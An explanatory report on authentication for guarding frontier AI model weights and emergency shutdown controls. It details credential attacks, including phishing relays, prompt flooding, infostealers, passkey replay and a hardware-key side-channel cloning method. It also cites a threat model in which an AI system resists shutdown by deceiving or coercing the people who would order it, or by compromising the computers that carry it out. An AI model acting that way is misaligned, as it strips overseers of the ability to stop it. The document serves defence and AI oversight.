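# Passwords, hardware keys and biometrics in the protection of AI model weights and shutdown controls

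## Weights, shutdown authority and the three kinds of factor

Authentication is how people prove their identity to a computer system. Developers of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) depend on it to control who can access a model's weights, the trained numbers that hold its abilities, and who can order an AI system to stop. A mistake in either case could be very damaging. A password, a small cryptographic device or a fingerprint can serve as proof of identity for both purposes, but much of the subject concerns how a method that suits the weights may be a poor fit for shutdown.

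### What weights are, and why nobody can recall a copy

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge. A thief would want the file because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that also grades the protection of weights on a five-level scale, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). These models are old and prices have changed, but the gap is so wide that training probably still costs far more than use. Besides the weights, a thief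 needs only computing hardware and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

While a model stays on its developer's machines, the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model elsewhere, where none of those controls apply. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose: "The original developer cannot control every copy or subsequent modification." The same is true of stolen weights, because the developer cannot delete files from someone else's disk.

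According to RAND, at least one, and arguably two, of the strongest models of their day have leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The owner of a leaked password can change it in a minute, but whoever steals a model can keep using it even after the developer trains a new one.

The size of frontier model weights helps defenders somewhat. The weights run to terabytes, so moving them takes time and leaves traces, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limits the rate at which data can leave the environments where it stores its weights. A password that gives access to the weights fits in a text message, so a thief seems to have good reason to start by stealing the credential, though the thief must still get the weights out afterwards.

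### What a shutdown order acts on

"Kill switch" is the popular term for an emergency shutdown system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares it with the safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. There are many places to intervene in an AI system, from a single chip to a whole data centre. Each has an owner with the technical control to carry out a shutdown order, who may not be the company that built the model. A shutdown credential is whatever a person or system must present before that order takes effect, so the first step is to establish which machine must accept the credential and who owns that machine.

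The simplest shutdown target is a running model, which the developer can stop serving from its own machines. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that this fails if copies already run on infrastructure the developer does not control. Shutdown therefore depends partly on protecting the weights, because the developer's own controls cannot stop a stolen copy.

A training run, the long computation that produces the weights, is a second possible target. Stopping it does not delete the versions of the weights already saved to disk, which still need guarding.

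Agents, which are models that take actions through software tools, are harder to shut down, and a developer may have many working together. Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent may hold credentials, tokens or accounts that no human knows about, and would keep that access after the known ones were revoked. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to halt the agents' own processes and also cut their links to the infrastructure running their models. It gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, where stopping the agent may not cancel the payment.

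The bluntest shutdown order is one that acts on a data centre. Even then, there may be no single switch that turns an AI system off, since, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) explains, AI systems run across many sites with robust backups. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Authentication settles whether the machine, or the person at the other end of the telephone, should obey an order, but obeying even a perfectly authenticated order may not stop the system.

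### Identification, authentication and authorization

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks to read a weight file. She types her username, which is identification, a claim about who she is that anybody could make. To prove the claim, she enters a password and touches a hardware security key, a small device that holds a private cryptographic key and signs login challenges without revealing it. This step is authentication. Finally, the server checks whether her account may read this particular file, which is authorization. The server may deny her access at this step even after authenticating her.

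*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025), standard SP 800-63-4 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplies most of the terms used here. In authentication, as NIST's *Glossary* defines it, the claimant proves "possession and control" of one or more authenticators, such as a password or a device, that belong to an account. The system then infers that whoever controls them is the account's owner. Nearly every attack on a login makes that inference false by having someone other than the owner present genuine proof.

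Keeping the steps separate also makes it clear which fix a problem needs. A thief with the engineer's password and key gets all her permissions, and stronger authentication might have prevented this. Stronger authentication doesn't help if the engineer herself steals the file, because she is who she claims to be. Only authorization can limit her, for instance through two-party control, in which the system requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. Anthropic lists such a rule for access to its weights.

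### The three kinds of factor

NIST recognises three kinds of proof, called authentication factors: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a hardware key; and something you are, such as a fingerprint or face. Multi-factor authentication requires at least two of the three.

Multi-factor authentication requires different kinds of factor. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* gives the example of a PIN and a password, which together still make one factor because the user knows both. Malicious software that records keystrokes captures a second password as easily as the first, and so does a fake login page that asks for both. When a password is combined with a hardware key, the attacker needs two different methods, one of which may involve getting hold of a physical object.

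NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* class a one-time code from a phone app as something the user has, even though she types it like a password, because the code is evidence that she holds the device that generated it. A printed list of recovery codes also counts as something she has. A hardware key unlocked with a PIN supplies two factors in one device, since she has the key and knows the PIN, which is never sent to the server. NIST accepts a fingerprint or face only alongside a physical authenticator.

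NIST grades whole logins on three authentication assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3. The main requirements, from NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, are these:

| Level | Proof required | Phishing-resistant login | Session limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One factor is enough | Not required | 30 days |
| AAL2 | Two different factors | The service must offer it | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle |
| AAL3 | Two different factors, including a cryptographic key that nobody can export from its device | Required | 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle |

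A login is "phishing-resistant" if a fake site cannot use the proof it tricks the user into giving. The standard requires the 12-hour limit at AAL3 and recommends the other time limits.

The levels are a convenient standard, but they have gaps that matter for AI. NIST wrote them for US government systems other than national security systems, and private companies may adopt them voluntarily. They grade how people log in, and Temoshok and colleagues state that the guidelines do not explicitly address machine-to-machine authentication. Yet software reads the weights every time a developer loads a model to serve it, and a shutdown order may pass through several machines after a person approves it. A company could therefore require AAL3 for its staff and still leave a poorly guarded service account with access to the weights.

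### Why weights and shutdown need different locks

Access controls on model weights and on shutdown both fail if they let an unauthorized person in, but those on shutdown also fail if they keep an authorized person out.

Locking an authorised person out of model weights is usually just a nuisance. An engineer who leaves her hardware key at home loses a day's work, but the weights are no less safe. The developer can therefore add more requirements and mostly cause irritation. The same requirements are more of a problem for an officer who must stop a fleet of agents at three in the morning, because each further item she must present is one more thing that can be missing. If, for illustration, the order needs three items and each is independently available 99 per cent of the time, she will be unable to give it about 3 times in 100.

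Shutdown controls still need authentication, because a false stop does real damage. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that workflows built on a model "could be disrupted overnight" if it suddenly became unavailable. An impostor with a shutdown credential could choose when to cause that disruption. But a false stop is easier to undo than a theft of weights, provided somebody has the authority to restart the system. This is an argument for tolerating somewhat more risk of a wrongful stop than of a wrongful download.

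Someone who wants an AI system to keep running, possibly the system itself, may try to keep the officer out, whereas a weight thief tries to get in. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could make a shutdown fail by deceiving or coercing the people who would order it, or by compromising the computers that would carry it out. Ordinary security features can also work against the defender. NIST requires services to limit failed login attempts on an account, which protects against guessing. Depending on how the service applies the limit, though, anyone who knows the officer's username might deliberately use up her attempts and delay her login.

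### How a credential fails

A credential, in the everyday sense of whatever a person presents to log in, can fail in seven ways:

- Guessed: an attacker tries likely passwords until one works.
- Tricked out of its holder: a fake website or a caller posing as an administrator persuades the holder to hand it over.
- Copied: malicious software records a password or duplicates a key file, and the holder still has the original.
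- Stolen: a thief takes the phone or hardware key itself.
- Lost: the holder forgets, breaks or mislays it.
- Bypassed: an attacker gets in without it, for example by hijacking a session that is already open.
- Compelled: a court order, a threat or violence makes the holder give it up or use it.

The same failure can affect the weights and the shutdown controls very differently. If a hardware key is lost where nobody can find it, nobody can use it to read the weights, but the loss may prevent a shutdown. Loss also tends to lead to bypass, because the holder will ask for a replacement. NIST calls this replacement process the weak point in many authentication mechanisms because the service has few ways left to check who is asking, cost pushes it towards cheaper and less secure checks, and staff who help with the replacement can be tricked.

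NIST's table of threats to authenticators has sixteen entries, from theft to untrustworthy insiders, but none covers compulsion, whether by force or by legal order. The closest NIST comes is to remark that some users collude with attackers by choice, and that "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective" about this. The omission is only weak evidence that compulsion is rare, since NIST might have left it out simply because a login system cannot tell a willing user from a coerced one.

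## Passwords and PINs

A knowledge factor is a secret that a person proves she knows, usually by typing it. NIST counts passwords, multi-word passphrases and numeric PINs as knowledge factors, and lets the user memorise the secret or write it down. The secret must be impractical for an attacker to guess or find out. The name of a first pet does not meet this requirement, because friends know it and it may be on social media. NIST forbids services to prompt users for such facts when they choose a password.

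### Server passwords and device PINs

When an engineer logs in with a password, her computer sends it to a server, which checks it against a stored record. The PIN on a hardware security key only unlocks the key and never reaches the server. NIST calls this kind of PIN an activation secret.

An attacker can guess a server password from anywhere with a network connection, and can try every employee's account at once. To guess a device's PIN, the attacker must have the device or control the computer it is plugged into. A server also holds records for all its users, which, according to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, makes it attractive to attackers who would accept any user's account. Someone trying to steal model weights may well be such an attacker, because the account of any engineer with the right permissions would be enough.

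A PIN can therefore be much shorter than a password. NIST requires at least four characters and recommends six, and the device must stop working after at most ten consecutive wrong entries. If the PIN is six random digits and the device locks after eight wrong tries, a thief has a one in 125,000 chance of getting in. With a random four-digit PIN and ten tries, the weakest combination the standard allows, the chance is one in 1,000. People who choose their own PINs often pick something like 123456, which a thief would try first, so NIST recommends that devices discourage the most common choices.

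Nearly all of this protection comes from the limit on tries. If a thief could copy the locked key off the device, the limit would no longer apply, and a computer could try all one million PINs almost instantly. NIST's highest assurance level, AAL3, therefore requires protected hardware to check the PIN.

A ten-try limit on PINs is awkward for shutdown, because an officer who misremembers hers ten times makes the device unusable. Server passwords allow more mistakes, since NIST lets a service accept up to 100 failures in a row before it disables the password. But a stranger would need the device itself to lock her out by entering wrong PINs. A PIN is probably the better choice for the officer, provided she has a second device.

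### How long guessing takes

With a cap of 100 tries, an attacker has almost no chance of guessing a decent password through the login page. An attacker who has stolen the server's password records is much more dangerous, because he can test guesses on his own machines without limit. NIST puts the speed of such attacks at "many billions" of guesses a second. The table is based on a trillion a second, which is high for a criminal but perhaps not for a state. On average, the attacker finds the password after trying half the possibilities.

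| Secret, chosen at random | Possibilities | Average time to guess |
|---|---|---|
| 6 digits | 10^6 | Half a millionth of a second |
| 8 lowercase letters | 2.1 × 10^11 | A tenth of a second |
| 8 characters from the 95 on a standard keyboard | 6.6 × 10^15 | 55 minutes |
| 15 lowercase letters | 1.7 × 10^21 | 27 years |
| 6 words from a list of 7,776 | 2.2 × 10^23 | 3,500 years |

The word list has 7,776 entries because five dice can land in 7,776 ways, so anyone can pick a word by rolling them. Six words give 7,776^6 possible phrases. A state with a thousand times the assumed computing power would cut the 3,500 years to three and a half, but a seventh word would multiply the work by 7,776 and raise that to about 27,000 years. The table also shows that length adds more strength than variety, since fifteen plain letters take far longer to guess than eight characters from the whole keyboard.

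These figures hold only for secrets chosen at random, and people rarely choose them that way. RAND reported in 2024 that 6 per cent of passwords are among the 1,000 most common and 54 per cent are among the top 10 million. An attacker making a trillion guesses a second can try all 10 million in a hundred-thousandth of a second. RAND took both percentages from an undated analysis on the code-sharing site GitHub, so they may not describe passwords today, and are even less likely to describe those of staff at an AI company.

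Common passwords also weaken the defence at the login page. If the 6 per cent figure held for a company of 1,000 people, about 60 would have a password from the top 1,000. An attacker who tries a few very common passwords on every account might get into one without reaching the limit on guesses for any account. RAND says that attackers used this technique, known as password spraying, on an older email interface to compromise the software company Citrix.

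### Salted and slow hashing

A well-run server stores a hash of each password rather than the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the server hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Someone who steals the hashes has to guess a password, hash the guess and check for a match.

Before hashing a password, the server should mix in a salt, a random value that it generates for each account and stores beside the hash. Without salts, everyone who chose "Password1" has the same hash. A thief who steals the hashes can then hash that guess once and compare the result with 10,000 accounts, or look the hashes up in a precomputed table. Salts force him to repeat the work for each account, even though he has stolen the salts too.

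NIST also requires a hashing scheme that lets services adjust how much computation each hash takes, and advises them to set that amount as high as they can without slowing logins too much. If a slower hash cut the attacker from a trillion guesses a second to 10,000, eight random lowercase letters would last four months on average instead of a tenth of a second. A password among the 10 million most common would still last no more than 17 minutes. Slow hashing therefore protects middling passwords but does little for bad ones. NIST further recommends that the server hash or encrypt the result again with a secret key that it keeps elsewhere, preferably in protected hardware. This could protect even bad passwords, because a thief who has the records but not the key can't check guesses against them.

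None of this helps a user who types her password into a fake page, because the attacker receives the password itself. NIST points out that a longer password doesn't help either. The password also stays the same at every login, so a thief can reuse it until somebody changes it.

### Reused, written-down and stored passwords

When employees reuse passwords, a breach at another company can expose them, even if their employer stores its passwords securely. In 2012, according to RAND, hackers accessed user credentials held by the file-storage service Dropbox with a password that an employee had also used for LinkedIn, from which it had leaked.

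Much of RAND's other evidence on careless handling is several years old. It cites a 2021 survey by Keeper Security in which 57 per cent of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes, 49 per cent saved them in unencrypted documents and 62 per cent shared them by text message or email. Keeper sells password managers, so it stands to gain from alarming numbers. According to Google Cloud figures from April 2023, which RAND also cites, weak passwords accounted for nearly half of the security incidents on its customers' accounts.

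SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* gives more recent figures. SpyCloud sells monitoring for stolen credentials, and its summary reports that 4 per cent of accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing staff logins, had passwords already exposed elsewhere, and that 6 per cent reused passwords. RAND used different measures, so these figures don't show that habits have improved.

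Software also uses passwords and keys, and programmers sometimes leave them exposed in code. RAND cites a finding, reported in 2022, that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub contained an unprotected password, key or similar secret. For a developer whose software loads model weights every day, one such leak could matter more than any password written on a sticky note.

### Malware that collects passwords

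An infostealer is a malicious program that copies the passwords and other useful data saved on a computer and sends them to a criminal. ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, reports that in 2023 an infostealer infected the computer of an employee of the telephone company Orange Spain. It took the employee's login for RIPE NCC, the organisation that registers internet addresses in Europe. The password was "ripeadmin" and the account had no second factor. The theft eventually led to a three-hour internet outage, which shows that a stolen password can be enough to switch something off. A stronger password would not have helped, because infostealers copy strong and weak passwords alike, but a second factor might have.

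SpyCloud says it recovered data from 13.2 million infostealer infections in 2025, with an average of 50 credentials per infection. About 40 per cent of the infected machines had antivirus or similar protection installed. Brokers sell the resulting access for about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. These figures don't show whether any broker has sold access to a frontier developer's weights.

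Stolen passwords plausibly lead to serious attacks, but the link is hard to measure. According to SpyCloud, 73 per cent of ransomware victims (organisations that criminals extort, often by encrypting their files) had suffered an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before. Without the same figure for organisations that escaped ransomware, it is unclear how much the leaks contributed.

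Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches. Excluding errors and insider misuse, attackers first got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 31 per cent of breaches and by abusing credentials in 13 per cent. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was the first time in the report's 19-year history that credential theft was not the most common way in. Attackers also use credentials after breaking in, and SpyCloud puts credential abuse at any stage at 39 per cent of breaches. Most of these attackers wanted money from ordinary organisations. A state seeking model weights might work quite differently, but it would have no reason not to use passwords that others had already stolen.

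### NIST's current rules

The current edition of NIST's authentication standard, SP 800-63B-4, requires at least 15 characters for a password used alone and at least eight for one used with another factor. The previous edition, from 2017, required only eight even for a password used alone, according to the website Rolling Thunder Security. Services should allow spaces in passwords and set any maximum length at 64 characters or more. They must also let people use password managers, which can generate and store long random passwords.

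Services must no longer require passwords to mix capitals, digits and symbols. NIST explains that someone who wanted "password" is likely to choose "Password1" if the rules require a capital and a number, and "Password1!" if they also require a symbol. Attackers know this and guess accordingly. Very complex passwords are also harder to remember, so people are more likely to store them somewhere unsafe. Services must instead compare each new password with a blocklist of common, predictable and leaked ones. The Active Directory figures support this choice, as SpyCloud reports that users were more than four times as likely to have an already compromised password as a technically weak one.

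NIST also bars services from making users change passwords on a schedule, and requires a change only when there is evidence of compromise. The usual argument is that people who must change a password every three months alter only the last digit, so a thief who has the old password can guess the new one.

Infostealers are a decent argument for scheduled password changes, which would at least limit how long a password works after an unnoticed theft. Help Net Security reports that half of ransomware victims with an earlier leak were attacked within 95 days of it. For the other half, a quarterly change would have voided the leaked password before the attack. But malware that is still on the machine will copy the new password too, and a thief may use a stolen password the same day. NIST's rule seems right for a company that searches stolen data for its own credentials and changes any it finds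 immediately, but it is harder to defend for a company that doesn't search.

### What a password does well

A password doesn't depend on a physical object, so a shutdown officer whose bag is stolen at an airport can still use hers from any computer she trusts. If the company learns of a theft, it can replace the password at once, whereas a new hardware key has to reach her physically. It can also give a password over a secure call to a deputy on another continent, who needs no special equipment. Passwords can also help when someone is being coerced into giving access, since some courts treat them differently from fingerprints and some systems accept a special duress password.

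These strengths matter less for protecting model weights. An engineer who can give a colleague a password over the phone can also give it to an impostor, and she may never notice the theft because she still has the password. A PIN on a hardware key would probably give the developer most of the benefits of a server password, more safely.

The main weakness of a password for shutdown is that people may forget it. People remember what they type every morning, but an emergency password might go unused for a year. Regular drills and a written copy would both help. NIST accepts that writing a password down is not necessarily unsafe and that the risk depends on how people do it. If six random words are kept on paper in a guarded safe, malware cannot read them and remote attackers cannot feasibly guess them, but the officer must be able to get to the safe at any hour.

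## Hardware keys, phones and one-time codes

A possession factor is proof that a person controls a particular device, such as a phone or a hardware key. Text-message codes, authenticator apps, push prompts and hardware keys all provide this kind of proof. The server receives only a code, an approval or a signature that nothing but the device should be able to produce, and an attacker can obtain some of these without being near the device.

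### Four proofs of possession

When an engineer enters a login code sent by text message, she shows only that she controls her phone number. An attacker who persuades the phone company to move the number to another phone will receive the codes instead. The codes may also stay valid for hours or days, according to *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019).

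An authenticator app generates codes on the phone itself, without relying on the phone company or needing a signal. The app and the server share a secret key, and both combine it with the current time to compute the same short code, usually six digits, which changes every 30 to 60 seconds. But the server has to keep a copy of the key, so someone who steals its records may be able to generate codes too.

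A push prompt asks the user to tap "Yes" on her phone. It can show what type of computer is trying to log in and roughly where it is, which gives her a chance to spot a stranger's attempt. But she can still approve a login she didn't start.

A hardware key signs a message from the server. The signature covers the address of the website that requested it, which the other three methods leave out.

### Registration and login with a hardware key

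Most hardware keys follow FIDO2, a set of open standards that includes WebAuthn, which browsers implement. FIDO2 relies on public-key cryptography, in which a private key makes signatures and a matching public key checks them. Knowing the public key doesn't help anyone make a signature.

An engineer registers her hardware key once with each site. During registration, the device generates a new key pair, sends the public key to the server and stores the private key (Roche, 2024, *EUCLEAK*). A thief who steals the server's records therefore gets only public keys, whereas stolen password hashes would let him test guesses at the passwords.

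Each later login has five steps, which Grafnetter (2026), in *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks*, describes in more detail:

1. The server sends the browser a challenge, a random value that it should accept only once.
2. The browser combines the challenge with the address of the page requesting the login, and hashes the result. The browser fills in the address itself, so the page can't lie about it.
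3. The device waits for the engineer to touch it. This test of user presence shows that somebody is there, though any finger will do. If the server asks for user verification, she must also enter a PIN or give a fingerprint.
4. The device signs the hash together with some data of its own. This data includes a record of whether it verified the user, and a counter that rises over time.
5. The server checks the signature with the stored public key. It should also check the challenge, the address, the verification record and the counter.

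In symbols, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end:

signature = Sign(private key, device data ‖ H(challenge, site address, request type))

The full standard lists 25 checks for the server to perform. Grafnetter, a researcher at the security company SpecterOps, stresses that the protection is only as good as these checks.

### The same login through a fake site

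An attacker can copy the login page an engineer uses and put it at an address one letter different from the real one. If the engineer doesn't notice, she types in her password and the six digits from her app, and the attacker's software enters both on the real site. The code contains nothing about where she typed it, so the real server accepts it and logs the attacker in. A 30-second expiry doesn't prevent this, because the relay takes only a few seconds.

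If the engineer uses a hardware key, the attacker can still start a login on the real site, receive a genuine challenge and pass it to her browser. But her key pair is tied to the real site, and the browser won't let a page at another address use it. Even if the device signed, the signature would cover the fake address and the real server would reject it. The attacker can't correct the address afterwards, because any change alters the hash and invalidates the signature. A signature saved from an earlier, genuine login should also fail, since the server has issued a new challenge.

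A hardware key is phishing-resistant because even an engineer who is completely fooled has nothing useful to give away. Training staff to check web addresses carefully might reduce the number who fall for a fake page, but an attacker who needs only one account can keep trying.

### Google's study of login challenges

Doerfler and colleagues, at New York University and Google, measured how often hijackers got past the extra checks, or challenges, that Google imposes on suspicious logins. For known attacks from February to May 2018, they looked up what had happened at the login page. The data covered 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to people attacking particular targets. The table gives the share of challenges that attackers failed to pass, with 95 per cent error margins in percentage points.

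| Challenge | Bots | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Authenticator app code | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | Too few cases |
| Push prompt | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Hardware key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | Both of two attacks blocked |

Text messages did noticeably worse than prompts, especially against targeted attackers. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that the details on a prompt help people recognise a stranger's login. They also think attackers may sometimes have taken over the victim's phone number, which would not help them answer a prompt.

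The perfect score for hardware keys is weaker evidence than it looks, because the margins of error of 25 and 28 points mean that very few attackers in the sample faced a key, and two targeted attacks are too few to support much of a conclusion. A better reason to trust hardware keys is that they check the site's address, and the study's results are consistent with that explanation.

The percentages may also overstate how well each method works, because they count an attacker who skipped a challenge to try another as having failed. Phishers skipped 45 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers instead counted accounts that a hijacker had entered by any route, they found that Google had stopped 92 per cent of the phishing attacks.

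The targeted attacks are the most relevant to an AI laboratory, but the data on them are thin. They involved only 214 Google accounts, and the researchers often did not know which techniques the attackers had used. A state that wanted a model's weights might spend months on one engineer and put malware on her laptop. Text messages failed about a quarter of the time against the attackers of 2018, which is a good reason not to rely on them. Prompts stopped 90 per cent of the targeted attacks, but a laboratory probably should not expect that rate today.

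### Microsoft's study of business accounts

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts at Microsoft, their employer. They started with accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of the sessions by hand and found 1,525 compromised accounts with multi-factor authentication and 15,195 without it.

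To estimate the total number of compromises, the researchers borrowed a method that epidemiologists use when people under-report something. They divided the number of known cases by the estimated share of all cases that it represented. With multi-factor authentication, that share was roughly 2.6 per cent, so the 1,525 known cases implied about 59,000 in all. The equivalent figure without it was about 7.1 million. As a share of all accounts, 0.0079 per cent of those with multi-factor authentication suffered a compromise, against 1.0071 per cent of the rest:

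risk reduction = 1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.2%

Organisations decided for themselves whether to require a second factor, so those that did may have been more careful in other ways. If so, the second factor accounts for somewhat less than the full 99.2 per cent. The figures imply that roughly 750 million accounts had multi-factor authentication, and most of them probably never faced a determined attacker.

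A second part of the study is more relevant to a laboratory because it covers only accounts whose passwords had leaked. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with multi-factor authentication on which attackers had tried the leaked password. The second factor failed for 1.44 per cent of them. The failure rate was 1.66 per cent for text messages, 0.99 per cent for app codes and 0.97 per cent for app notifications. The study gives no separate result for hardware keys.

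A failure rate of 1.44 per cent is excellent for one account but less reassuring for a company with many. If an attacker had the passwords of 50 engineers, and each attempt had an independent 1.44 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting into at least one account would be about 52 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent. A laboratory's staff may be more alert than average, but a state's attackers are probably more skilful than the people who were trying leaked passwords in 2022.

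### Prompt flooding and the Uber breach

An attacker who already has the password can get past push prompts without a fake website. Each login attempt sends the owner a new prompt, so the attacker can keep trying until the owner taps "Yes" out of confusion or to make the prompts stop.

In September 2022, the ride-hailing company Uber said an attacker had broken in through a contractor's account. The attacker had probably bought the contractor's password after malware stole it from the contractor's personal device. The contractor rejected the first requests to approve a login but eventually accepted one, and the attacker then reached employees' accounts and several internal tools.

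Some services now show a number on the login screen and make the user type it into her phone, which stops people from approving prompts absent-mindedly. This doesn't stop a relay attack, because a fake login page can show the number too.

Hardware keys prevent the remote version of this attack, since someone in another city can't trigger a touch request on the engineer's key. Malware on her own computer still can, and Grafnetter shows that it can flood a Windows user with genuine-looking login dialogs until she approves a malicious one. A laboratory should probably treat an unexpected request to touch a key as a security incident, even if the engineer refused it.

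### Stolen sessions and weaker methods

After a successful login, the server gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. Anyone who copies the token may be able to use the account without the password or the hardware key. The infostealers that collect saved passwords can also take tokens. *Pass-the-Passkey Bypasses MFA Without Breaking FIDO2* lists session handling among the weak points around passkeys, which are FIDO login credentials.

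NIST's 12-hour session limit at its highest assurance level helps, but at one gigabit a second a thief could still copy about 5.4 terabytes in that time, which might be enough for a whole model. Limits on how fast data can leave would slow the theft. A developer could also require a fresh touch of the key before any sensitive action, so that a stolen session token alone would not be enough. The same rule would help protect shutdown controls, where a false order might take only seconds to give.

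In a downgrade attack, the attacker gets a site or its user to fall back on a weaker login method. For example, the attacker might use a fake page to tell an engineer that her key isn't working and ask for a text-message code instead. *How Attackers Bypass Synced Passkeys* (2025) reports that phishing kits can force such a fallback.

Google (2019) says that it may use a weaker challenge, such as asking for the last sign-in location, when an account has no recovery phone number, and that protection against phishing can then drop to 10 per cent. To limit downgrades, Google does not let someone who fails a challenge pick an easier kind. Doerfler and colleagues note that this may keep a legitimate user locked out until she gets back to a trusted device or network.

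A laboratory that issues hardware keys but leaves text-message codes switched on is much less protected than it seems. For access to weights, the sensible choice is to turn off the weaker methods and bar the help desk from restoring them for any caller with a convincing story.

### Attacks on passkeys in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 SquareX, a start-up that sells browser security services, announced what it called a "major passkey vulnerability". The attack needed a malicious browser extension or a flaw in the website itself, as SquareX explained in SecurityWeek. Biometric Update's *Passkey defenders push back on cybersecurity vulnerability claims* reports that critics called such claims spurious.

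The critics have a point, because FIDO2 relies on the browser to fill in the site's address correctly. But a company guarding weights can't assume that its browsers will do so, so the attack is still a good reason to control which extensions its engineers install.

More seriously, Grafnetter found in July 2026 that Windows was writing complete login signatures to an event log that ordinary users could read, in some cases from another machine. Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, did not properly enforce the single use of each challenge, so an attacker could take a signature from the log and replay it to enter a privileged account. Zahn (2026) notes in *Pass-the-Passkey* that the log held a signature with a limited lifetime and never the private key. Even so, the attack worked against people who used their hardware keys correctly. Grafnetter cautions that Microsoft may have fixed some of the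 problems since.

Other attacks target synced passkeys. A device-bound passkey stays in one piece of hardware, while a synced passkey is available on all of the owner's devices through a cloud account, such as a Google account. The owner keeps a synced passkey if she loses her phone, but an attacker may be able to go after the cloud account or the syncing process instead of the device.

*Pass the Passkey*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes three attacks on passkeys that Google syncs. Google's system encrypts the private keys, and a protected cloud service uses them to sign challenges for devices it recognises. All three attacks start with malware on the victim's Windows computer, but the malware doesn't need administrator rights.

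In the first attack, the malware uses the computer's identity key to ask the cloud service for a signature. The victim touches nothing and sees no prompt. The signature records that nobody checked a PIN or fingerprint, so a website that requires user verification should refuse it. GitHub refused it, but eBay accepted it despite requiring verification, and fixed the fault after Unit 42 reported it.

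The second attack also works against careful websites. The malware makes Chrome register the computer with the cloud service again, and the attacker adds his own verification key during a gap in that process. The service then treats his requests as if the victim had entered her PIN, and he no longer needs her computer.

The third attack steals the master key that protects all the victim's synced passkeys. Chrome briefly holds this key unencrypted in memory during registration, and the malware copies it. The attacker can then decrypt the private keys of all her current and future passkeys. Unit 42 says Google's current system has no way to replace a stolen master key.

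Jungco (2026), in *New Google Password Manager Attacks Can Hijack Synced Passkeys*, writes that Unit 42 did not report seeing criminals use these techniques. The techniques also concern one product on one operating system. But any system that restores private keys to a new device needs a recovery process, and an attacker can try to trigger it.

Synced passkeys can qualify for AAL2, NIST's middle level, according to Intercede, which sells both synced and device-bound passkeys. Yubico's *New NIST guidance on passkeys* says device-bound passkeys can reach AAL3, which requires a key that nobody can export. Yubico makes hardware keys and benefits from this guidance, but it seems right for access to weights.

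### Cloning a hardware key

Device-bound keys depend on a chip that is supposed to protect its secret even when an attacker has the device. In September 2024, Roche, of the French security laboratory NinjaLab, showed that the secret could sometimes be extracted from the chip in the widely used YubiKey 5 series. The flaw had existed for about 14 years, during which the chips and their software passed about 80 high-level security evaluations.

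For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number k. It then produces two numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and N is a fixed public number. The attacker can learn everything in this equation except k and d. If he also finds k, he can rearrange it to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

The time the chip took to compute k⁻¹ varied with the numbers involved. Roche could measure these variations by holding a small probe over the chip and recording its electromagnetic field, and could eventually work out k from them.

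A thief would steal the victim's password, if the account uses one, and then take her hardware key. He would open its case, record it for a few minutes while it signed challenges, and return it before she noticed. Analyzing the recording took Roche about 24 hours, and he thinks better software could do it in under an hour. The thief would then have a clone of the key that worked for that account until she revoked the key.

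Roche estimates that the basic equipment costs about €10,000. He also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, though he believes a cheaper one would have been enough. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes an attempt by the security company NCC Group to repeat Roche's work in two weeks with a home-made probe. The team captured the right signal but ran out of time before recovering a private key. This suggests that a small, skilled team can make the measurement, but that the full attack takes more work.

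A state could easily afford the attack. It would be harder to take an engineer's key, open it and return it looking untouched, and an earlier teardown had destroyed some YubiKey models. If the key requires a PIN to sign, the thief would presumably need the PIN too.

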